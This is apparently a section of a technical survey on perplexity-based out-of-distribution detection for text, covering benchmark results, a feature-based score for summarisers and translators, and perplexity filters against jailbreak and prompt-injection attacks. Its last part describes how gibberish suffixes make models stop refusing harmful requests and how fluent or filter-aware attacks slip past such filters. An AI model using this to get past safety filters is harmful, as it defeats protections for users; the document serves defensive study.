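In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguish two ways text can be unfamiliar. In a background shift, the style or subject changes but the words that determine the label do not, as when a system that judges the tone of film reviews receives book reviews. In a semantic shift, the text belongs to a class missing from the training data.

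They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the normal texts and used its perplexity as the outlier score, because the raw likelihood depended too much on the length of a text. For comparison, they trained a classifier and treated low confidence as a sign of an outlier. The table gives AUROCs for some of their tests. SNLI and MNLI contain pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second.

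| Trained on | Outliers | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.969 | 0.826 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| News on 5 topics | News on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| 4 classes of Wikipedia text | The remaining classes | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| MNLI | MNLI with a phrase repeated five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
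| MNLI | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |

The last two rows come from test sets built to be difficult. In the other tests, perplexity did better on 11 of 12 background shifts and worse on both semantic shifts. This makes sense because perplexity depends on every word, while a classifier relies mainly on the words that matter for the label.

None of these 14 pairs showed an inversion. Twelve of them were background shifts, which came from testing six pairs of datasets in both directions. Perplexity worked in both directions, unlike likelihood with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Still, detecting a background shift is not always useful. The classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 92.0% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of SST-2 test reviews, so a detector that rejected the IMDB reviews would mostly have rejected text that the classifier labelled correctly.

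The inversion also occurs with repetitive text. If two sentences are identical except for one word, the second is easy to predict from the first, so the pair gets a low perplexity. Repetition raises likelihood in text much as a smooth background does in a photograph. These outliers are not hard to recognise, since a simple classifier based on word counts, trained on examples of them, separated them from normal pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.97.

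### Summaries and translations

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied models that turn one text into another. They trained one model to summarise BBC articles and another to translate between English and French. They first tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the perplexity of the model's output.

Their alternative uses the network's internal features. They fit one Gaussian to the features of the training texts, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and another to those of a broad collection of texts, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The score of a feature vector z is

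$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

This is a log-likelihood ratio between the two Gaussians, up to a constant and a factor of 2, so it combines a background model with a density over learned features. The table gives AUROCs, with both scores computed on the output.

| Task | Outliers | Perplexity | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.958 |
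| Summaries | Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Summaries | Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Translation | Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.845 |
| Translation | Computing texts | 0.343 | 0.951 |
| Translation | Film and television subtitles | 0.359 | 0.959 |
| Translation | Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.355 |

For most of the translation sets shown here, perplexity tended to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Perplexity measures how probable the output is given the input, and a model can respond to an unfamiliar input with a stock phrase to which it assigns a high probability. For example, the summariser sometimes reduced a CNN article to "All images are copyrighted". The feature score failed only on legal texts, which shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other set did.

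Ren and colleagues also asked people to rate the summaries. Perplexity had a rank correlation with quality of 0.256 on BBC articles, but only 0.068 on chat conversations. Across all sources, the correlation was 0.300 for perplexity alone and 0.415 when it was combined with the feature score. Perplexity was therefore somewhat informative about quality, but least so when the input was unfamiliar.

The models in both studies are tiny by current standards. Today's largest models are trained on so much of the public web that it is often unclear which texts count as out-of-distribution.

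### Gibberish in prompts

Some automated attacks add a string of near-random tokens to a harmful request so that a language model no longer refuses it. These strings are very improbable as text, so a filter can reject prompts with high perplexity. Jain and colleagues tested two such filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), one that scores the whole prompt and one that scores short windows of it.

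Windows help because averaging over a long prompt can hide a short string of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 480 ordinary tokens, each with a negative log-likelihood of 3 nats, and 20 gibberish tokens at 10 nats each. The gibberish raises the perplexity of the whole prompt only from 20 to about 27, but the perplexity within the gibberish is about 22,000. Attacks designed with the filter in mind almost always got past the whole-prompt version, but only 20% got past the windowed one.

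Attacks written in fluent language generally get past both kinds of filter. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on emails with hidden instructions for an AI assistant. The filter worked extremely well against attacks made of unreadable tokens but poorly against readable ones. Likelihood under image models similarly detects random noise but misses outliers that are easy to predict.

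Perplexity filters can also flag harmless text. Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, according to the Gemini report. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, cites a 2023 finding by Alon and Kamfonas that relying on perplexity alone can cause many false alarms. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts raises about 100 false alarms for each attack.

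*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested a different attack on 21 prompts for Qwen2.5 models. The attack raised the average perplexity of only nine prompts and the maximum perplexity of only two. The perplexity of ordinary prompts also varied so much that any threshold would have produced many false alarms or many misses. The paper recommends perplexity filters only in combination with other defences. However, they add little computation, because a language model already computes the probabilities they need.
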